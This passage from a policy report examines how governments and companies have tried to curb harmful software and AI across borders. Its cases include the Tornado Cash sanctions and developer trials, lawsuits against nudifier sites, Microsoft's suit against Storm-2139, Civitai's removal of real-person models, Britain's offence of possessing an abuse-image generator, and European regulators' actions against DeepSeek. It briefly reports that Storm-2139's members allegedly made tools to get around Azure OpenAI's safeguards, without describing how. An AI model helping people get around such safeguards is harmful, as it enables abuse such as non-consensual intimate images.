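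The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The judges gave OFAC's definition no special weight. They reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can control (600 Camp, *What is "property"?*, 2024). They rejected the district court's comparison of the smart contracts to vending machines, which also make sales without staff, because a vending machine has an owner. They also held that the smart contracts were neither "contracts" nor "services" under OFAC's own definitions (Willkie, 2025). The judges acknowledged that their ruling left some harmful technology beyond the reach of sanctions, but said that Congress would have to change the law.

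The ruling covers only programs that no one can alter. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) contrasts these with contracts that an operator can update or disconnect. The court did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an entity, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*.

The Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and notified the district court. In a public statement quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), it cited "novel legal and policy issues". The users argued that delisting did not end the case. In April 2025 the district judge agreed, ruled the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

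### The developers' trials

Prosecutors could still charge the people who wrote the program. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, two days after the designation. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. The judges held the developers responsible for the laundering because the program worked as designed. Pertsev left prison under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his appeal.

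American police arrested Roman Storm in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted him of conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction in September 2025. The United States had also charged Roman Semenov, a third developer, but did not have him in custody for the trial. He stayed on the sanctions list when Tornado Cash came off it, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

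Two weeks after the Storm verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, was not a crime. American prosecutors built their case largely on what the developers did besides publishing, such as running a website for the mixer and profiting from it. The Dutch reasoning would be more useful against the developer of Heron, the attack-writing model, because it is based on how the program was designed. But both men lived in countries that wanted to prosecute them, and neither conviction stopped the pools.

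### Fewer users, but still a lot of money

Because every deposit is public, researchers could measure the effect of the sanctions unusually well. Before the August 2022 sanctions, Ethereum users made more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Cristodaro and colleagues found that transactions on Ethereum fell by more than 90% within a month, and by about as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, two other blockchains where Tornado Cash runs. Weekly totals on Ethereum then settled in the low hundreds and barely recovered, if at all, in the three months after the sanctions ended.

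The program worked as before, but it had become harder and riskier to use. Major wallets (apps for holding and sending cryptocurrency) disabled access or displayed warnings. Companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused requests for Tornado Cash. Well-known developers publicly distanced themselves from it. As people left, the pools hid the remaining users less well, which gave them another reason to leave.

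The two main studies disagree about the amount of money in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues confirm the lasting fall in transactions. But they also report in their abstract that net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) returned to their earlier levels or exceeded them in most pools.

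The transaction counts that Cristodaro and colleagues publish support the New York study. By June 2025, users had made 1,294 more deposits than withdrawals in the 100 ETH pool on Ethereum. Adding the smaller pools gives the amount that should still have been inside:

(1,294 × 100) + (1,531 × 10) + (2,944 × 1) + (4,139 × 0.1) ≈ 148,000 ETH

This is almost three-quarters of 200,000. If the pools did lose two-thirds of their money by early 2024, much of it must have come back afterwards. The sanctions drove away most of the activity, but a smaller number of transactions kept a lot of money in the mixer.

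### Which intermediaries complied

Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, and a transaction takes effect once it is in one. Ethermine, a company that produced blocks, had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner. It stopped processing them after the designation, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), but other miners continued.

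After Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in September 2022, many blocks began to pass through companies called relays. Four relays claimed to follow the sanctions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how Ethereum orders transactions, found that only Flashbots had complied fully before 8 November 2022. The other three, bloXroute's "Regulated" relay, Blocknative and Eden, had let sanctioned transactions through. When OFAC updated its sanctions list that day, none of the four adapted promptly. Flashbots was still relaying transactions for a newly listed Tornado Cash address three weeks later.

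Even perfect compliance by these companies would only have delayed the transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, each from a producer chosen at random. If 90% of producers refuse a transaction, the user waits ten blocks on average, or two minutes. If half refuse, the average wait is 24 seconds. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks from producers that did not cooperate rose over time.

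The wallets mattered more than the relays because most people did not know how to use Tornado Cash without a wallet. A skilled user could contact the program directly and needed only one block producer willing to include the transaction.

### Thieves and lawful users

None of these studies separates thieves from lawful users, and addresses do not show who owns them. But the two groups had different reasons to stay or leave. A person who wanted privacy for a salary or a donation risked a penalty for using a sanctioned program and could stop, while a North Korean hacker was already under sanctions and needed to hide stolen money.

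The early figures fit this explanation. Daily deposits fell by about 83% after the designation, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*. Yet between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited 47,057 ETH, worth about $63 million. The average was almost 100 ETH per address, far more than most people need to hide. Only 75 of the addresses had deposited before the sanctions, but the others may also have belonged to earlier users, since anyone can create a new address.

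Some thieves left for other mixers, and at least one group came back. In November 2023 police seized Sinbad, a mixer that North Korean hackers favoured. By March 2024, Elliptic was tracing money stolen from the exchange HTX into Tornado Cash, which was still under sanctions. Unlike Sinbad, Tornado Cash had no operators or servers that police could reach.

Thieves have kept using Tornado Cash since the sanctions ended. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) describes a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift, which attributed it to North Korean intelligence. In November 2026 the hacker sent 25,700 ETH, worth $61.6 million, to the mixer within two hours.

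The loss of lawful users probably still made laundering harder. The largest pool takes 100 ETH at a time, so the Drift hacker needed at least 257 deposits. In mid-2025, that would have been roughly as many as everyone on Ethereum made in a week. Investigators have a better chance of following stolen money when the thief makes a large share of the deposits. The sanctions may therefore have hindered thieves mainly by driving away lawful users. Those users lost a privacy tool, and some needed permission to lawfully withdraw money they had in the pools.

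### Weights as property or a service

Suppose Country D has a sanctions law like the American one and wants to forbid its residents from downloading Heron. It would first have to show that the law covers a published file.

Weights look more like property than the Tornado Cash pools do. Nobody can take control of a pool, but each copy of Heron is stored on a drive whose owner can delete or change it. A developer that publishes a model under a licence also claims some continuing rights over it. Country D could argue that these rights give the developer an interest in every copy, although it is uncertain whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced during training. The argument would be weaker if the developer had given up all its rights or an anonymous user had uploaded a modified version.

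Another obstacle is that American law has exempted "information or informational materials" from this kind of sanction since 1988. In 2020 judges relied on the exemption to block a ban on the video app TikTok. The exemption might also cover a free download of weights, unless export controls already applied to the file.

Paid access to Heron on a company's servers is much easier to classify. The company runs the machines, charges for access and can turn customers away, so it provides a service in the ordinary sense. The service also has an owner, which the pools lacked. The Tornado Cash ruling would be little help to such a company.

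### Weights as speech

The argument that publishing weights is free speech began with lawsuits over encryption software. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority found that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion because they set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment,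 the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects source code.

*The Open Weight Paradox* treats this tradition as a constitutional barrier to restrictions on published weights. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, goes further and argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". Under that view, a government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to draw it narrowly.

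Rozenshtein (2024) replies in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to communicate with each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether a chatbot's answers are communication from any human, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

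The functional argument seems stronger for a model like Heron. Researchers do study weights, but no one can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything, and the majority in the Bernstein case stressed that it was not protecting all software. Even if a court found that weights are speech, it could still uphold a ban. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A ban on Heron because it can break into browsers would have a similar justification, unlike a ban on a model because of the opinions it produces.

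Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. His proposal would let lawmakers act before the courts decide. Based on the Bernstein case, the protections might be clear criteria, a short deadline for licensing decisions and a quick appeal to a judge. These protections would make a licensing law more likely to survive a challenge, and a short deadline would also suit a field in which open models catch up with closed ones within months.

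A licence requirement would still bind only publishers within the government's reach, so Heron's developer in Country A could ignore it. If Country D were the United States, the developer would have no First Amendment claim of its own, since the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad lack First Amendment rights. But an American repository could claim a right to publish the file, and American users could claim a right to receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld a right to receive communist literature from abroad.

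### From a mixer to a model

Like Tornado Cash, a published model has no owner who can withdraw it, and ordering one website to remove it doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Hugging Face would probably remove Heron as quickly as GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, and someone would probably repost it. Casual users might then give up trying to use it, particularly if popular apps blocked the file.

But a 90% fall in use would do much less damage to Heron than it did to Tornado Cash. A mixer protects each user less as others leave, whereas a model works equally well however few people use it, so driving away every lawful user wouldn't make Heron any worse at writing attacks. Country D would also have trouble measuring any fall in use, because people who run a model privately leave no public record.

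Hardware gives Country D an advantage the Treasury did not have. Ethereum's computers run Tornado Cash for anyone who pays a small fee, and a transaction needs only one willing block producer to go through. A large model needs expensive chips for as long as someone is using it, and the owner of those chips can refuse a customer. The advantage shrinks when an attacker rents chips for only a few hours or uses a smaller model.

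## Sexual deepfake services and the models behind them

Unlike Tornado Cash, nearly every website that makes fake nude images has an operator. These services, often called nudifiers, use AI to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, usually without the subject's consent. According to a survey for UNICEF, 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been targeted (cited in Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Victims, a city government, regulators and companies have all tried to stop nudifiers run from abroad, and the record of cross-border enforcement is longer here than for any other kind of harmful AI model.

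### Finding and serving ClothOff

ClothOff is one of the best-known nudifiers. In early 2024 the Guardian reported that it had more than four million visits a month and linked it to two people in Belarus. The operators had disguised their payments, one of which led to a London-registered company that claimed to sell products for architectural projects. The company behind the website is registered in the British Virgin Islands.

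In October 2025 a teenager and her parents sued over the app ClothOff in a federal court in New Jersey. They claim that it lacks the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025). New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reports that classmates had used the app on photos of her and other girls about three years earlier, and that Yale Law School is helping with the case.

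The plaintiff can sue without help from the Belarusian police, but she has to serve the defendants, meaning give them formal notice. Three months after filing, her lawyers were still trying to do so. Usually, a government office in the defendant's country delivers the papers under a treaty. An American judge can allow another method, such as email, if it gives fair notice, the circumstances justify it and no international agreement forbids it. In *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Parkhomenko* (2024), a federal court in Washington State found that no agreement barred email service on defendants in Ukraine and Belarus. A New Jersey judge could find that decision persuasive but would not have to follow it.

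If the operators ignore the lawsuit, the court can rule against them by default. The family would probably never collect damages in Belarus, so an order that other companies obey would be more useful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that a default judgment in a similar case could lead to orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which could shut down a site even if its owners never came to court.

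### San Francisco's lawsuit

Pfefferkorn was talking about a lawsuit that David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, filed in August 2024 against the operators of 16 nudifiers. City officials called it the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The city said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

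Many operators had hidden their names. The city traced some of them through their payment and search providers, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2025) reported that by 2 June 2025 ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Some domain registrars and registries had cooperated during the investigation. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running such sites. The office's list of other defendants did not include the company behind ClothOff.

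By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Chiu told Mantzarlis. It expected default judgments against at least three more and was still trying to serve another. Chiu said eleven sites had shut down "at least in California", only one more than in June. A site that blocks Californians can still serve people elsewhere.

The lawsuit got results before any trial because the sites relied on outside companies, some of which were willing to help. But there were many more sites. In July 2025 Indicator, Mantzarlis's publication, counted 85 nudifiers that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

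### Blocks, app stores and traffic

Regulators have mostly tried to keep nudifiers out of their own countries. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data. In November Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech, one of the San Francisco defendants, £50,000 because its nudifier did not check users' ages. The site had already blocked British visitors. The same month, another company withdrew three popular nudifiers from Australia after a warning from the Australian regulator. That company and Itai Tech were both British, so they had more to fear from a regulator than ClothOff's operators did.

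Apple and Google had removed ClothOff from their app stores by January 2026, and most social media platforms had banned it. One of the New Jersey family's lawyers said people could still use its website and a bot on the messaging service Telegram. That month the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, still found 55 nudifiers in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. San Francisco then ordered both companies to remove such apps and estimated that they had probably made millions in fees, according to Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026).

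Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether ClothOff's overall traffic fell. This would be hard to tell from visits to one address, because a move to a new domain would look like a loss of users and visits through a VPN would seem to come from the wrong country. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these measures closed some ways of reaching ClothOff and left others open.

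### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Some people make sexual deepfakes by misusing a lawful company's model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleged that they used stolen customer credentials to access the service and resold that access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* lists non-consensual intimate images of celebrities among the results of the abuse.

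Microsoft filed the case under seal in a federal court in Virginia, which unsealed it in mid-January 2025. By then the court had let Microsoft seize the network's website, aitism.net. Filing in Virginia helped because Verisign, which runs the register of all .net names, is there, so a judge could take the name away from its owners wherever they lived.

Some members quickly blamed one another, and suspected members emailed Microsoft to accuse others, according to The Record. Participants in the network's chat channels also published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. These messages helped Microsoft's investigators.

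On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) and an amended complaint: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) describes them as alleged developers of tools for getting around the service's safeguards. Microsoft had also identified members of the network in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

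The main public results are that the group lost a website, four defendants were named, and members of the group quarrelled. The report of the quarrel comes from Microsoft, whose account covers only the first few weeks. A civil court could not arrest anyone, and a judgment would have little effect on a defendant who stayed in Iran.

Microsoft had a great advantage over the other plaintiffs because the models ran on its own servers. It could cancel stolen credentials and examine its records without asking any government. The developer of an open-weight image model cannot cut off users this way, because running the model requires no credentials from the developer.

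### Civitai and the card processors

Many such models were on Civitai, an American website where people share image models and pay to generate pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Most were small files that adapt a general image model to one person's appearance. Women were the subjects of 96% of them. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since late 2022, or about 430 times each on average.

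Card processors forced Civitai to change without a court's involvement. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made content depicting real people harder to find. It still lost card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy its on-site currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai then banned all models of real people, citing both payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

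Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the models Civitai had held, if the Oxford count is roughly right. The two counts may define a model of a real person differently, and neither includes copies on private drives.

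Other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art. In July 2025 it also announced restrictions on depictions of celebrities, citing payment processors. Card companies could press both sites within weeks because both sold something. They have less influence over a repository with other sources of income.

The removals probably made the models harder for newcomers to find, because Civitai had put thousands of them in one searchable place. But users had already downloaded the models millions of times before the ban, and the notice period gave them time to download more.

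### A British offence of possessing a model

Possession laws can apply to people who already have a file. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in Britain to produce, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. It defines a generator as a thing "made or adapted" to create such images or to help create them. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the term includes model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

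Before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, AI-generated child abuse images were illegal in Britain, but the models used to make them were not. The government's factsheet on the Act describes offenders who adapt ordinary models to produce abuse images and sell them to others. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, discovered a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims.

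The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created a companion offence for tools that make fake intimate images, including nudifiers. The offence covers people who make or supply such a tool, but not those who only have one.

| | Child abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying | Illegal | Illegal |
| Possessing | Illegal | Not covered |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
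| Status | Not in force on 28 July 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The possession offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* starts only on a date chosen by ministers, who had not set one by 28 July 2026. Prosecutors cannot use it until then, so there are no convictions to judge it by. The companion offence is also very new. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, more than three months after that offence began.

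The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the difference is large.

A person in London commits the same offence whether they download a model from a server in a safe-haven state or buy it from a neighbour. The Act also covers British nationals and companies that act abroad, but not foreigners who make a model abroad.

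A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know that a file was an abuse image generator and promptly removes the file once it knows. After a complaint from the police, a British repository could therefore have to delete the file or face prosecution.

### How to prove possession

Police first have to find a suspect. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, platform data and borders hinder British investigations of people who make deepfakes. A possession charge avoids part of this problem because the main evidence is on the suspect's own device, but police still need a lead to find that device.

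Sellers' records are one promising way to identify buyers. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests across 19 countries after Danish police caught a man who ran a website with AI-generated abuse images. His customers had paid for access, and investigators had identified 273 suspects. That case concerned images, but someone selling models could leave similar customer records.

Officers could also look for models at the border. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. A scan then checks the device against a police database of known files in about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent and got useful intelligence from 70% of them. But the scan finds only files already in the database, which consists of abuse images. Police would have to add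 known models to it, and the scan would still miss new ones.

Once police have the device, prosecutors must connect the file to the device's owner. Download records, account names and recent use could show that the suspect controlled the file and knew it was there. Deleted files are harder to use because the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that a man did not possess deleted images if he could no longer retrieve them.

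Prosecutors would also have to show what the model was for. This may be the hardest part, because nobody can tell from the weights. The seller's description, messages between buyer and seller, and images made with the model would help. Police can keep a model as evidence and examine it because the Act has a defence for criminal investigations.

The accused also has defences. One covers people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another covers people who did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The accused has to prove either defence, which makes the prosecution's task easier but also puts some pressure on innocent people who collect many models without checking them.

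A similar law could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects people who privately possess AI-generated abuse images at home, if the images depict no real person. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that British law has no real counterpart to this protection. If Americans may keep some of these images at home, a court might also hesitate to punish them for keeping a model that makes only those images. The argument would be much weaker for a model made to depict a real child.

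### General-purpose models

In a factsheet, the British government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who adapt models to make abuse images. Judges will apply the words of the Act rather than this statement of intent, but the Act also seems not to cover developers of ordinary image models, which are made for many uses, even if some users abuse them. Users who produce abuse images with such a model are already breaking the older law on images.

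A model whose safeguards someone has removed is a harder case. The person who removed them has adapted the model, but may have done so to make lawful adult images or simply to avoid refusals. The model's purpose would be clear from an advertisement aimed at abusers, but not from a neutral description. The nudifier offence deals with this by using a test of what a reasonable person would think the tool was for. The possession offence has no such test, so the courts will have to decide how much weight to give the maker's intentions, the advertising and what the model does best.

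According to the law firm Clyde & Co, the Act also makes it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and lets ministers make further rules about illegal AI-generated material. The factsheet's assurance concerns only the image-generator offence, so developers of general-purpose chatbots still face a risk from the chatbot offence.

Country D could write a possession offence for Heron in similar words. Heron's purpose would be easy to prove, because its developer trained it to write attack programs. But a ban on models "made or adapted" for hacking would probably not cover GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that can also write them. A ban based on what a model can do would cover GLM-5.3, but it would also criminalize many people who now use the model lawfully.

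Heron also has legitimate uses, unlike an abuse image generator. Companies hire security testers to attack their own networks, so D would need a licence or a broad defence for them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already avoids this problem by making the offences depend on intention. It is a crime to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, or to obtain one in order to commit an offence, but simple possession is legal.

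Police in other countries would also be less willing to help. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so a foreign force that seizes a seller's customer list has good reason to pass on the British names. The operator of a repository in Country B, where Heron is legal, would have no such reason to tell D who had downloaded it.

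## DeepSeek and European regulators

A government can control its own market without another state's help. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. DeepSeek had no office in the European Union, so regulators there could not search its premises or question its managers, but they could try to stop it from serving Europeans.

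### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It had already removed its app from the Italian app stores, and it claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

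The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) confirms that the app had gone from the stores by 30 January, but notes that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians, regardless of its plans, and ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It also found that DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards and failed to appoint a representative in the EU.

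The order was binding, but the Garante addressed it to DeepSeek rather than to Italian internet providers, so its effect depended on the company's compliance. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, reports that the order was still in force a year later.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp decided against a fine because Berlin could not have enforced it in China.

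On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must review such notices promptly, but they decide for themselves how to act on them.

Both companies refused to block the app. In its 2025 annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*), the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced a formal complaint to them, which might be followed by an out-of-court dispute procedure. The app was still in the German stores in late January 2026, and no result of the complaint seems to be public.

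Apple and Google may have had legal doubts about Kamp's case, which relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data to other countries. Christakis and Raj point out that, under official EU guidance, these rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. They think the Garante had a stronger case because it relied on the duty to keep data secure. An app store can easily recognise a nudifier, but it is badly placed to decide whether the transfer rules apply.

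### Demands that DeepSeek accepted

DeepSeek did make some changes for Europe. Two weeks after the Italian order, it added a section for European users to its privacy policy. In May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, and it did so within a week.

DeepSeek also reached an agreement with another Italian regulator. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) had investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that chatbots make things up. Although it had denied operating in Italy, the company agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below its chat window and to invest in reducing such errors. The authority closed the case without finding an infringement.

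South Korea got more concessions from DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine, without their consent. DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. It then stopped those transfers, let users keep their prompts out of training and published a Korean privacy policy. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

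Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously than European ones because the Korean regulator had imposed harsh penalties before, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also suggest that South Korea mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country. Market size cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU has almost nine times as many people as South Korea and its countries share a data protection law. DeepSeek also had fewer than 200 employees and a dozen regulators to answer, so disorganisation may explain some of its silence.

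The demands also differed in difficulty. Naming a representative, adding a warning and rewriting a policy take little work. Berlin wanted DeepSeek to stop sending data to China, where it kept its servers, or else prove that Chinese law protected Germans' data as well as European law did, which no Chinese company could easily do.

### A blocked app and a free file

All these measures concerned DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or sell a model. A person who runs R1 on a computer in Milan sends no data to DeepSeek, so the Italian order does not affect them. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, notes that people could still freely download the weights from sites including Hugging Face after Italy banned the app.

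People who could not run R1 themselves could use it through other hosts. Microsoft and Amazon began to offer it from their own data centres within days of the Italian order. Microsoft forbade its employees to use DeepSeek's app, which, unlike Microsoft's copy of the model, sent data to China.

This is a good outcome for a privacy regulator, because Europeans can use the model without giving DeepSeek their data. The same outcome would be bad with Heron, the attack-writing model, because it would be just as dangerous on Microsoft's servers as on its developer's.

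### Use after the blocks

Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out, according to American government figures that Christakis and Raj cite. This total does not show how many of the downloads came from countries that had restricted the app.

Microsoft's researchers estimated that DeepSeek's share of chatbot use was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, and between 11% and 18% in several African countries. Its share was low in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators at least partly limited DeepSeek's use in the West and had no visible effect elsewhere.

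The second half of that conclusion is safer than the first. DeepSeek's share was also low in the United States, where anyone could use the app on a private phone, and most European countries only investigated the company or issued warnings. Westerners also had plenty of other chatbots. DeepSeek did best where American services were restricted or too expensive, and in some regions it came installed on Huawei phones, so app stores could not control access to it. Comparing Italy with a neighbour that did not order a block would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

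### The AI Act and developers outside the EU

Data protection law was awkward to use against DeepSeek because regulators had to find a privacy violation. The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves and applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is. The developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. A developer with no establishment in the EU must also appoint a representative there to keep the documents and deal with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

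Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the representative. They lose the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", and must then also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters active at a time and by the number of tokens in the training data. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

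6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1 was small by comparison. DeepSeek would probably have kept the exemption for R1 unless the Commission had designated the model on other grounds the Act allows, such as its abilities or number of users. A threshold based on computing power can easily miss an efficiently trained model.

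The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. The law firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026).

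It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers against a developer outside Europe. A request for documents may never become public, and four months is a short time for anything more serious. The Garante, for example, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 but did not fine OpenAI until 21 months later, and OpenAI appealed.

Regulators also have to collect any fine they impose. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has refused to pay fines from five European regulators, which total about €100 million. If the EU cannot collect from a company in a friendly country, it is unlikely to do better in China. DeepSeek has a GDPR representative in Vienna, but this is a firm that provides representation as a service, so regulators can send it letters but cannot seize DeepSeek's money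 from it.

Withdrawal would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. CEPS therefore proposes placing legal duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The EU has more influence over these companies than over DeepSeek, though a withdrawn model could reappear elsewhere, as Civitai's banned models did.

### Bans on government systems

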